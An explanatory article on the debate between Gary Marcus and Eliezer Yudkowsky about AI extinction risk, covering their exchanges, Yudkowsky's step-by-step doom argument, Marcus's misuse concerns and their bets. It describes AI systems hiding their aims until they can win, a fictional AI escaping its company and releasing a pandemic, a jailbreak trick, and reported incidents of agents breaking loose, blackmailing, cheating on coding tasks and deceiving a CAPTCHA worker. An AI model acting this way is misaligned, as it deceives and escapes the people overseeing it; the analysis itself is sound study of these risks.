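# Gary Marcus and Eliezer Yudkowsky on whether advanced AI will cause human extinction

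## The two men, their exchanges, and what they agree on

Gary Marcus and Eliezer Yudkowsky are American writers on artificial intelligence (AI) who have each spent years warning the public about it. Since 2023 they have spoken at the same conference and on the same podcast, and Marcus has reviewed Yudkowsky's book. They largely agree on how poorly anyone understands or controls modern AI, but disagree about whether more advanced AI would kill everyone.

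Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a professor emeritus at New York University. Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), a podcast interview, credits him with six books, among them *The Algebraic Mind*, *Kluge* and, with Ernest Davis, *Rebooting AI*. The public knows him mainly as a critic of large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar systems, which learn by predicting text. He would rather see more work on neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit rules, logic or programs. In May 2023 he testified before the US Senate alongside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He still comments often, and Fortune's *Gary Marcus* page lists articles up to May 2026. That October he warned on television that AI will cause deaths, and called self-regulation and the White House's safety frameworks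 insufficient, as Moriarty reported in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026).

Yudkowsky is a decision theorist and writer who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, he first tried to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can handle new problems across most fields about as flexibly as a person. He then realized that such a system could be very hard to control, and potentially deadly, so he turned to alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend, including when they cannot check it. By 2022 he no longer expected humanity to solve that problem. On April 1 of that year, he announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, calls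 the announcement "ostensibly" an April Fools' joke.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The "it" is superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* quotes their prediction that everyone will die if some group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and present understanding. They allow that better methods might one day make it safe.

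Much of the argument depends on the difference between extinction, which leaves no one alive, and catastrophe, which is a very large loss of life or a breakdown of society that some people survive. People in the field also quote figures for "p(doom)", a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction. Some include lesser disasters, so two people can give the same number and mean different things.

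### The exchanges, 2023 to 2025

The written record contains little direct argument between the two men. They answer each other at length on one podcast, and nearly everything else is Marcus commenting on Yudkowsky.

Marcus brought up Yudkowsky's scenarios in his March 2023 essay *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*. He had just signed an open letter of concern about AI from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and some readers wondered whether he had changed his mind about LLMs. He still thought they were a detour on the road to AGI, and his immediate worry was what he called mediocre AI, meaning unreliable systems in wide use with access to the outside world. But Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had said of AI disaster that "it's not inconceivable", and Marcus thought the phrase fitted some of Yudkowsky's long-term scenarios as well as the nearer dangers, such as fraud and terrorism,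 that worried him and Europol.

A few weeks later, both men spoke in the same session of the TED conference in Vancouver. Marcus called for a neutral, global nonprofit to govern AI, and for systems that combine ChatGPT's statistical power with a more trustworthy, logic-based component. Yudkowsky spoke next. According to MediaPost, the organizers had invited him only days before, to add a more urgent voice. Axios' *The global elite is excited and terrified by AI* (2023) reports his central point that people could probably solve the problem with unlimited time and retries, but will have neither. Neither man answered the other on stage.

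A year later, Marcus (2024) assessed the session in *TED, AI, and the test of time*. He called Yudkowsky "AI's darkest pessimist" and himself a realist, and judged that the realists had done best so far. He saw no sign that anyone was closer to a machine with the means or the motive to annihilate humanity, though he added that this did not guarantee anything about the future. This was a weak test of Yudkowsky's forecast, which concerns machines smarter than humanity. Nobody had built one by April 2024, and Yudkowsky himself had said that the ChatGPT of the time was quite unlikely to kill everyone.

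He said so on the podcast *Conversations with Coleman*, at the roundtable that remains the main source for what the two men think of each other's views. The writer Coleman Hughes hosted, and the third guest was Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who was then on leave to work at OpenAI. Aaronson posted a transcript, titled *Will AI Destroy Us?*, about a month after the recording. The recording dates from the early summer of 2023, since the guests talk about Marcus's Senate hearing that May as recent, and Aaronson joked in his post about Twitter's change of name to X, which happened in late July. He used GPT-4 to tidy the automatic subtitles, then corrected them by hand. In the opening exchanges, a rawer transcript of the episode differs from his only in minor wording.

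Aaronson recalled that when Marcus and Yudkowsky disagreed at the roundtable, he sometimes sided with one and sometimes with the other, and that occasionally they both argued against him. Marcus and Yudkowsky had evidently argued before, since Marcus said he "always" came up against Yudkowsky over the assumption that very bright machines would be malicious.

Marcus and Yudkowsky are often mentioned together in connection with debates that only one of them took part in. In May 2025, Marcus debated AI doom at length with Liron Shapira, the host of the podcast Doom Debates, in *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira*. *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*, on the Alignment Forum, preserves a Twitter argument between Yudkowsky and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

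In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had been producing antisemitic and violent text for days, and the company seemed unable to stop it. In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, Marcus argued that xAI was handling alignment by trial and error, and he cited two of Yudkowsky's posts on X in support. In one, Yudkowsky called any alignment plan terrible if it "relies on the Internet not being stupid". In the other, he said the AI industry was decades away from the safety and professionalism of the Chernobyl control room on the night the reactor exploded. Commenting on the first post, Marcus said he could not see how training data alone would ever produce alignment in a system unable to represent moral principles and reason about them.

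The book came out two months later, and Marcus reviewed it for the *Times Literary Supplement*. The physicist Max Tegmark had already called it the most important book of the decade, while the *New York Times* had likened it to Scientology. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, Marcus placed the truth somewhere between these two views, and he gave his newsletter readers the summary "Don't panic. Don't dismiss."

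The fullest public account of Marcus's review is in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who disagrees with Marcus's conclusions. Marcus called the book deeply flawed but instructive, and reduced it to three premises: that superintelligence will inevitably come, that it will inevitably seek to eliminate all humans, and that people can do nothing to stop it except not build it. He mostly accepted the first and thought the other two much less firm than the authors do. Mowshowitz considered this "quite a good review" because Marcus kept to what matters and stated plainly what he believes. But he objected to the wording of the second premise, because the book predicts an AI that is indifferent to people and has other uses for the matter they are made of, while Marcus had focused on whether it would bear them malice.

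### What they agree on

Both men expect machines smarter than people. Marcus said so in his first answer at the roundtable, though he thought they might take ten years, fifty, a hundred or possibly a thousand to arrive. He considered the ability to cope flexibly with unfamiliar kinds of problem the most important part of general intelligence, and thought GPT-4 had little of it. GPT-4 had been trained on the rules of chess and a great many games, yet it still made illegal moves. Yudkowsky also ranked GPT-4 below a teenager, but he saw "no obvious blocking point" ahead and expected engineers to keep pushing until something went wrong. Marcus has since moved somewhat closer to him on timing, and allowed in the 2025 review that superintelligence might come relatively soon.

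Neither man knows of a method that would align such a machine. When Marcus asked why engineers could not hardcode a rule against annihilating the human species, Yudkowsky answered, "We don't know how," and Marcus agreed that the technology did not exist. To show how elementary the unsolved problems are, Yudkowsky described an agent with two possible goals and a button that selects between them. The agent should neither try to get people to press the button nor try to stop them. If it builds a copy of itself, it should want the copy to depend on the button too. This is hard because an agent pursuing the first goal will achieve less of it if somebody switches it to the second, so it has a reason to guard the button. MIRI worked on the problem for years, but it was still unsolved in 2023. Marcus did not dispute that, but he complained that MIRI had tried one particular approach and that almost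 everyone else was now working on some variation of an LLM.

Marcus and Yudkowsky shared a low opinion of the technique companies used to make chatbots behave. As Aaronson explained it, hundreds of contractors rate tens of thousands of a model's answers, marking down the offensive or dangerous ones, and the developer then adjusts the model to give the kind of answers they liked. Aaronson thought this gave GPT at least a semblance of morality, but left open how far it would carry over to new situations. He said Yudkowsky considers it only a fig leaf in a powerful enough AI. "It's pretty fig-leafy," said Marcus. "I'm with Eliezer there."

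They had different grounds for saying so. Marcus pointed to jailbreaks, the tricks by which users get round a model's restrictions. A model that refused to explain how to build a bomb might explain it if the user claimed to be writing a play, and Marcus concluded that the model had never understood why the restriction was there. Yudkowsky expected later models to understand it. He argued that anything smart enough can work out what its raters want to see, but that this doesn't show whether it cares about what they want when they are not looking. He predicted that it would not. A model that nobody could jailbreak would therefore answer Marcus's objection but not Yudkowsky's.

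They were closer on where the field was heading. Yudkowsky said that in one sense the field had been better off two decades earlier, and that AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, was much more controllable than GPT-4. Marcus agreed, saying that AlphaGo had a well-specified task and people could more or less interpret what it was doing, whereas the field had since "fallen in love" with a technology it controls poorly. This comparison is a little generous to AlphaGo, which also relied on neural networks that are hard to interpret and was controllable largely because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. But that supports their point, since LLMs work in the open world, where nobody can write down the rules or the score. When Yudkowsky said that everyone dies if things go on in a straight line, Marcus replied that he would "almost" accept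 that for the sake of argument, and asked whether things had to go on that way.

The recent remark of Yudkowsky's that resonated most with Marcus was "We don't have a plan." Marcus agreed that there was no full plan, or anything close to one. Both men wanted governments to start on international agreements, but Yudkowsky wanted much stronger ones. Marcus proposed a global agency and early work on treaties, so that a framework would exist if a crisis came. Yudkowsky wanted all the chips that can train advanced AI in licensed, monitored data centers, a ban on training anything more powerful than GPT-4, and a readiness to destroy a rogue data center with conventional weapons. His book similarly urges the nuclear powers to strike any country that pursues such research, according to a scathing review in The Spectator Australia. Marcus thought the world was nowhere near the point of bombing data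 centers. But he shared the fear that rivalry with China would stop governments from acting at all, and said it was "entirely possible that we will screw ourselves".

Marcus still stands by all of this. His 2025 review opened with a list of points on which he agrees with the book: rogue AI is possible, nobody has a solution to alignment, finding one is both very important and very hard, governments should be more concerned than they are, and the short-term benefits of AI may not be worth the long-term risks. At the roundtable he had even accepted a conditional form of Yudkowsky's conclusion. Aaronson said that if humanity gets only one try at aligning a superintelligence, and failure destroys all life on Earth, then "we're screwed", and Marcus agreed.

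Yudkowsky believes that humanity will get only one chance to build superintelligence safely, and that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Marcus expects serious harm from unreliable AI and from people who misuse it, but he thinks humanity will probably get more than one chance and that extinction is unlikely.

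## Yudkowsky's case that superintelligence would kill everyone

Yudkowsky has set out the whole argument at least twice. In June 2022 he posted *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a numbered list for readers who already knew the field. Three years later he and Soares rewrote the case for the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book has new examples, many involving LLMs, but the reasoning is much the same.

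### How strong the claim is

Yudkowsky's claim assumes that superintelligence is built with present methods. He has called extinction "a certainty on the present tech", but in the 2022 list he guessed that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He has also said he would be far more hopeful given 50 years and unlimited retries.

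Yudkowsky also sets a low bar for success. He would accept a powerful AGI that did some vital job with a less than 50 percent chance of killing over a billion people, and he counts any outcome with survivors as a solution to alignment. He thinks nearly all the difficulty is in getting the chance that everyone dies noticeably below 100 percent.

Some of the figures people quote also depend on when superintelligence is built. Kraus recalls that Yudkowsky once told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. That figure includes the chance that somebody builds superintelligence while Roose is alive. In October 2026, Soares said he thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left, though he does not consider the outcome inevitable, as reported by Gioino (2026) in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to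 his 401(k) in a decade*.

### The argument step by step

The argument assumes that machines will surpass human ability. Yudkowsky's example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. He and Soares expect the same to happen in other fields, because no law of physics prevents it, companies want to build superintelligence, and AI can speed up AI research.

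1. Companies grow AIs; they do not design them. Engineers set up billions of numbers, and a training process adjusts these over trillions of words until the system performs well. Nobody can read the finished numbers and tell how the system will behave, any more than parents can read their baby's genes. Yudkowsky knows of no general way to put a particular goal inside such a system, or to check that it is there.

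2. Training for success produces goal-directed behavior. The chess program Stockfish defends its pieces and lays traps, and Yudkowsky and Soares are happy to say that it "wants" to win, without meaning that it feels anything. A mind that learns to succeed at hard tasks learns to want in this sense. They think natural selection gave humans their wants in a similar way.

3. Knowing what people want differs from caring about it. If an AI has a false belief, its predictions fail and training corrects it, so capable AIs should all arrive at roughly the same picture of the world. Nothing comparable corrects a wrong goal. Many different goals lead to the same good behavior during training, and the differences show only in situations that training did not cover. Yudkowsky therefore expects an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its alignment does.

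4. An AI indifferent to people would use the resources they need. Almost any ambitious goal is easier to reach with more energy and matter, and with nobody around who can switch the AI off. People in the field call this instrumental convergence. The AI need not hate anyone, since, in a line that Collier, in *More Was Possible*, quotes, people are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The book considers whether an AI might keep humans as workers, trading partners or pets, and rejects each possibility.

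5. A capable enough AI would hide its aims until it could win. If it understands that its makers will retrain it when it misbehaves, it has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are, and its good behavior then reveals little about them. In Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario, the AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins and persuades someone to mix them. The result is microscopic machinery that spreads through the air and kills everybody within the same second. He offers this as a minimum, since a smarter mind would probably find something better. Soares compares the contest to a chess game against Magnus Carlsen, in which he would be sure of losing but unsure which piece would deliver checkmate.

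6. Alignment therefore has to work the first time an AI is able to defeat humanity. If it fails then, nobody is left to try again.

### The evolution analogy

Yudkowsky's argument that training will not instill the intended goal relies heavily on one historical case, human evolution. Natural selection favored a single, well-defined quantity in our ancestors called inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly the number of copies of their genes that they and their relatives passed on. Hardly anyone pursues it. People want food, sex and company. Those desires used to lead to surviving children, but people now also eat ice cream and use contraception.

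Yudkowsky thinks the timing matters. He pictures human intelligence taking off over about 50,000 years. When farming began, about 40,000 years in, people's wants still matched genetic fitness fairly well. The mismatch came later, in a short burst of new technology, so someone who had checked on humans at the dawn of farming would have seen little to worry about.

The analogy shows that a process can select very hard for one simple thing and still produce a general intelligence that pursues other things. But a single case cannot show how often this happens, or that the mismatch must be deadly. Human evolution is also not a complete failure of alignment, since there are more than eight billion people and most parents care a great deal about their children.

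Evolution and AI training also differ in mechanism, and Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) consider this difference critical in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They point out that natural selection can change only the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every connection directly. They think it resembles learning more than evolution, and learning is fairly predictable. For example, someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending at interest will very likely condemn it too. Kraus adds that evolution had no engineer supervising it who could pause it, run test cases and make changes.

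Yudkowsky anticipated the first objection in 2022, when he predicted that readers would say gradient descent has "less of an information bottleneck". He replied that they were ignoring the only known case in which an optimization process produced general intelligence. That is a fair point about how to weigh evidence, but it does not explain why finer control over a network would not also bring finer control over its goals. To explain that, he needs the more abstract argument that training corrects false beliefs but not wrong goals. The lending example is weaker than it looks, though. Christian Europe condemned interest for centuries and then largely came to accept it as commerce grew, and Yudkowsky fears this kind of change in values under new circumstances.

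The philosopher Maarten Boudry doubts that "goal" means the same thing for AIs as it does for evolved creatures. He argues that evolved creatures want to survive and resist interference, while an AI's objectives give it no stake in its own continuation. Yudkowsky answers that an AI needs no survival instinct, because "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". An AI trying to fetch coffee therefore has a reason to keep running. How much that reason matters depends on how far ahead the AI plans and how stubbornly it pursues the task, and developers have at least some control over both.

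### The first-try problem

Yudkowsky traces most of the danger to what he calls the "first critical try". Engineers can learn a lot from weak systems, because people survive the failures. But eventually somebody will run a system that could kill everyone, and whatever they have done to align it must already work. He and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, whose faults may appear only when it is too far away to repair.

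Yudkowsky doubts that tests on weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones. Deceiving the programmers is an alignment problem that appears only above some level of ability. If it emerges about halfway through the sequence of alignment problems, around half of them will first appear in systems that may already be deceptive. Researchers could try to provoke these problems early, in the laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the deadly ones and find fixes that still work in a much smarter machine.

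Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, thinks the claim that humanity gets only one try requires a fast takeoff, meaning a sharp jump from below human ability to far above it. She found only two sentences about fast takeoff in the book's introduction, and no defense of it. She argues that humanity gets more than one try if progress is continuous. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her essay, saying that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff, but he did not convince her.

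Barnett and colleagues make a similar case using Microsoft, which would be hard for anyone to shut down but cannot take over the world. They expect AIs to spend time between those two points, where developers can watch and correct them, much as OpenAI patched its models from GPT-1 to GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in the book's online supplement with a story about people who try to enslave dragons. In the story, it makes little difference whether the dragons grow up quickly or slowly, because they will roast their keepers once they are mature.

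Yudkowsky is right that the problem does not strictly require a sudden jump. However slowly AI improves, there will be a first time it could win. But slow progress narrows the gap between the last system people can safely test and the first one they cannot. It also leaves time for a misaligned AI to rebel too early and fail. The dragon story leaves this out, since every dragon waits until it is fully grown. His case therefore depends heavily on whether misaligned AIs would reveal their misalignment while they were still weak.

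Developers might also use AIs from that middle range to help solve alignment, which Kraus considers perhaps the best reason for optimism. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI could help researchers see what goes on inside a network, but say that seeing a problem is different from fixing it. They argue that an AI able to find the solution by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people could not tell a correct solution from a wrong one. Kraus thinks it is hard to rule out a system that is smart enough to offer useful ideas and still reliably harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is stronger against handing the whole problem to an AI than against using one for pieces of work that people can check.

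### Whether a misaligned AI would win

Three chapters of the book follow Sable, a fictional AI that secretly copies itself out of its company, gets access to biology labs and starts a pandemic. It then makes itself superintelligent and covers the Earth with power plants. Kraus thinks people could stop Sable at each stage. Companies and labs could tighten their security, and cheap language models could read an AI's memories and emails for signs of malice. There might also be billions of other capable AIs by then, some of them on humanity's side. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to steer those AIs either, and that they might cooperate with one another and leave humans out.

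Kraus also finds the people in the story implausibly passive. Sable's makers do no real safety testing even once it can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and later nobody suspects that an AI might be behind the plague. In the summer of 2026, real AI agents broke into other companies' systems and the public learned of it, so it now seems even less likely that nobody would suspect an AI, though society might still not act in time.

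### Whether today's AIs are evidence

Barnett and colleagues mainly object that no observation could count against the theory. If it predicts disaster from future superintelligence but nothing in particular about earlier systems, nobody can test it until it is too late. The book's supplement offers some evidence of "alien drives", such as blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks by another Claude model, Grok's antisemitism, and chatbots that drove users into delusion. Barnett and colleagues answer that these failings are rare and very human. Collier similarly argues that these systems learn from human writing, and that chatbots flatter users simply because flattery keeps them coming back.

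Yudkowsky and Soares give friendly behavior little weight because companies train chatbots until they sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by that logic, a coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison the office. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody has trained the coworker to seem harmless. It also makes sense to learn more from bad behavior that survives training than from good behavior that training rewards. Still, a theory is hard to disprove if misbehavior counts for it and good behavior doesn't count against it, so its defenders need to say in advance what they would expect to see if it were wrong.

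Some people accept that current models behave well but are not much reassured. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about later ones. Readers who defended the book against Barnett and colleagues argued that some dangers will appear only in very capable systems. One added that humanlike goals are not necessarily safe, because a person who became superintelligent might also cause disaster.

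*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) came out on September 16, 2026, a year after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. It begins with the year's events, reporting that agents had learned to automate hours of programming and that Anthropic had "stumbled upon" hacking ability to match a nation-state's. It also reports that agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May and were attacking other companies by July, and it describes swarms of them working together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. It faults OpenAI for admitting this late and only in part.

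A month later, Soares said that the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had given him hope because it publicly demonstrated parts of his argument without, as far as anyone knows, doing lasting harm, Gioino reports. He also now thinks that a real escaped AI would probably move faster than Sable does in the book. The summer's events support his view that capable agents may pursue a task in ways their makers never wanted. But people noticed, survived and studied these failures, as Barnett and colleagues also expect in the middle range.

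### The treaty

Yudkowsky concludes that humanity should not build a superintelligence if it cannot learn to align one by trial and error. In 2022 he doubted that voluntary restraint would prevent this. He estimated that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others could too. He thought an agreement among the biggest companies would only delay this unless progress in both chips and software stopped everywhere. In his view, somebody would have to use a powerful, aligned AI to stop anyone else from building one that would destroy the world, and no AI weak enough to be safe could do that.

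In his 2023 *Time* essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wrote that if the moratorium began in the United States, China would have to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage.

Yudkowsky and Soares now propose an international treaty that would monitor data centers and cap training, as Yudkowsky called for at the roundtable, and would also shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence. Nobody could own more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without international monitoring. According to Collier, companies were training their leading models on tens of thousands of chips by 2025. Such a low limit makes sense if, as Yudkowsky expects, better algorithms will let smaller and smaller groups build dangerous systems.

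Soares cites American strikes on Iran's uranium enrichment sites as a precedent for using force against a country that refuses to comply. He told his interviewer that he could imagine supporting air strikes on data centers even in Canada, if the data centers had a real chance of producing superintelligence.

Collier reports that more mainstream AI safety organizations regard such policies as unworkable, and ruinous for the world economy if they were carried out. She also argues that the proposal depends entirely on particular beliefs, including that the danger will come from a single AI that other systems cannot monitor or counter. This is slightly overstated, because a government could favor a halt even if it thought disaster much less likely than Yudkowsky does, and Kraus himself says that even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high. The odds do affect what else is worth trying.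 Kraus thinks less drastic measures could do a lot of good if alignment turns out to be fairly easy, but they would mostly delay extinction if Yudkowsky is right that alignment must work on the first try.

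## Marcus's case about unreliable AI, misuse and the limits of language models

Marcus mainly worries that companies are giving unreliable AI access to more and more of the world, and that careless or criminal use of it could cause a catastrophe even if no one builds a superintelligence. He also thinks more data and computing power will not remove the cause of LLMs' unreliability. Events since 2023 support his warning about access better than his account of what LLMs cannot do.

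### Power and access

In his March 2023 essay *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, Marcus objected that much of the writing on AI danger considers only AGI and superintelligence, when people of ordinary intelligence have caused all kinds of trouble throughout history. He thinks the critical variable is often power, which in practice tends to mean access, so an idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world.

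LLMs were quickly gaining access to software and people. The start-up Adept.AI had just raised $350 million to let them operate almost any software. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 could get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, the kind of puzzle websites use to keep bots out. Aaronson recalled at the roundtable that when the person asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it was visually impaired. Criminals were also taking an interest. Europol had just warned that LLMs would let fraudsters write convincing phishing messages faster and in greater numbers, and imitate the style of particular people.

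In one of Marcus's scenarios, cheap propaganda leads to accidental nuclear war. He only sketches the steps in between, but they are easy to fill in. LLMs make propaganda almost free, and terrorists also use them to plan and raise money. An attack then happens amid a flood of false reports about who was behind it. If governments have given automated systems too much power, one of those systems, or an official relying on it, may respond to a threat that does not exist.

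This chain of events doesn't require an AI that is smarter than people or has aims of its own. But any step might not happen, and governments could interrupt the chain at several points, most simply by keeping unreliable software away from weapons. Marcus wrote that "we have no earthly idea" how likely such outcomes are, and he doubted that such a catastrophe would wipe out humanity.

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed a small example of unreliable AI with real access: Claude had given Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide and had submitted 20 visa forms, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Access to live websites was enough for both actions, and neither required a superintelligence or a criminal. Anthropic responded by cutting its internal evaluations off from the internet. The break-ins of that summer fit Marcus's category less well, because the agents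 did their damage through skill. "Mediocre" is therefore the wrong word for some of the systems that now cause trouble, although his point about access applies at least as much to skilled systems.

Marcus did not want people to choose between present and future risks. When Dan Brickley, a Google researcher, asked where AI ranked among the world's dangers, Marcus replied that sepsis kills fewer people than cancer but doctors should still work on it. AI could also worsen other dangers, including pandemics and rogue missile launches. He saw LLMs as a dress rehearsal for technology that might be harder to control. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* reports that he was still using the phrase in December 2025.

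Yudkowsky gives present harms much less weight. He told the roundtable that social media had done significant damage, but that if AI were certain to do no more harm than that, people should "plow ahead and reap all the gains".

### Why he thinks LLMs are the wrong road

Marcus's technical criticism goes back to an experiment he described to Hoffmann in *Not on the Best Path*. In 1998 he trained small neural networks to copy numbers, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks could copy some even numbers they had not seen, but they consistently failed on odd ones. Every even number in binary ends in 0, so the training never required them to produce a final 1. A person who understood the rule "copy the number" could easily have copied the odd numbers too.

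He concluded that neural networks are good at filling gaps between their training examples but poor at going beyond them. He thinks LLMs have the same weakness on a far larger scale. At the roundtable, he said GPT-4 could play the first 15 or so moves of a chess game because it had memorized openings, but it played badly once the position was far enough from anything in its training. He also said a human can write a biography without making anything up, whereas GPT-4 would invent a source and supply the year and page numbers. A model that has learned what references look like can produce a plausible one even if the work doesn't exist.

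Aaronson was less impressed by these examples. Without Google, he said, he might invent a half-remembered citation himself. He had also seen progress. Asked to prove that there are finitely many prime numbers, GPT-3 gave a bogus proof, while GPT-4 recognized that the claim was false. A reader of Aaronson's blog disputed the chess example and published a post arguing that GPT-4 can play. Marcus suspected that companies train their models on the mistakes critics post online, so fixing a famous example is little evidence that the general fault is fixed. His caution is sensible, but it means that a fair test of his claim needs problems nobody has solved.

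If Marcus is right about this weakness, it is a serious obstacle to AGI, because he defines general intelligence largely as the ability to handle unfamiliar problems. More data would widen the range of problems a model covers without teaching it to cope with problems outside that range. In February 2025, Marcus wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that pure scaling, the use of ever more data and computing power, had failed to produce AGI after investments of about half a trillion dollars. He still expects AGI eventually. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, a reply to a journalist, he wrote that he would bet a lot on diminishing returns from LLMs, but not "the entire species". He argued that even a 5 percent chance that he was wrong would justify preparing immediately.

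Marcus gives the same explanation for why nobody can impose firm rules on an LLM. A rule such as "don't lie" has to hold in situations nobody listed in advance. If a model has learned only from examples, he expects it to follow the rule near those examples and break it elsewhere. He therefore thinks LLMs are a dead end for alignment, though a great tool for writing code.

Marcus's alternative is neurosymbolic AI, in which a neural network would do fast pattern recognition and a symbolic program would reason with explicit rules. He compares this to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's division of human thought into a fast, automatic system and a slower, deliberate one. He counts AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a success for this approach. But he told Hoffmann that such hybrids would only get researchers "part of the way".

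Some newer evidence favors hybrids of neural and symbolic systems. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger describe a purely symbolic program they built for ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles. It solved 13 percent of the public puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the previous year's best purely neural entry, it scored about 32 percent on the contest leaderboard. They report that the combination beats either part alone.

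Puzzles, however, have correct answers that a program can recognize. An explicit rule against harming people would require a definition of harm precise enough for a program to apply. Marcus wants young researchers to look for ways to represent values explicitly, and he agreed with Yudkowsky in 2023 that nobody yet knew how.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky does not deny that LLMs have these flaws, but he expects engineers to fix them before AI becomes capable of killing everyone. When Marcus raised the bomb-making jailbreak at the roundtable, Yudkowsky replied, "This will be solved before the world ends." In his view, an AI too stupid to understand the restriction would also be too stupid to cause extinction. Marcus said that this would still leave "a catastrophe-level problem", and Yudkowsky shrugged.

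Yudkowsky's reply matters for Marcus's program because a more reliable AI can do more. Fixing hallucinations (the false statements that LLMs present as fact) would reduce some of the harms Marcus fears, but it might bring closer the danger Yudkowsky warns of. The fix would reduce both risks only if it also gave people control over what the system pursues, as Marcus hopes explicit rules would.

Yudkowsky also said he would not be very surprised if by 2025 there were LLMs that "just don't make stuff up anymore", while Marcus said that would surprise him. At the end of 2025, Marcus judged that GPT-5 had not solved hallucinations and that LLMs were still unreliable. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (November 2026), he acknowledged that there was an argument that things were improving, though perhaps not fast enough to justify the investment.

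Marcus made the stronger case in that exchange, but it settles little. Yudkowsky had only called the outcome unsurprising, and neither man named an error rate. By the standard they discussed, a model that invents one fact in ten thousand fails, as does one that invents one in ten. Yudkowsky was also arguing that superintelligence could still kill everyone after the hallucinations had stopped, because "they weren't the same problem". The continued errors do count against his suggestion that an AI with such flaws must still be stupid, because by late 2026 models that Marcus still considered untrustworthy were helping to solve famous problems in mathematics.

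### The bets

Marcus has offered to bet money on his forecasts. In 2022, Wadhwa and Marcus challenged Musk over his optimism about AGI in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered him a $1 million bet against it, and the investor Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million, as Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*.

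Musk did not reply, so there was never a bet. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists Musk's forecast as missed. Marcus would have won, but the terms heavily favored him. As he pointed out, he needed to find only one kind of intellectual work that the best humans could do and AI could not.

Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, is a better test. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which they published on December 30, 2024, lists ten tasks. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. A bettor would normally need to be about 91 percent sure of winning to take Brundage's side.

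Six of the tasks are within reach of ordinary adults or human experts:

- follow the plot of a new film, and know when to laugh
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
- write short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- reliably produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert

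The other four tasks are much harder. With little or no human involvement, AI would have to write Pulitzer-caliber books and Oscar-caliber screenplays, and make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries. The last task is to turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, succeeding on all 20 papers in a test. Completely separate systems for each task would not count. The two men suggested limiting each task to about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

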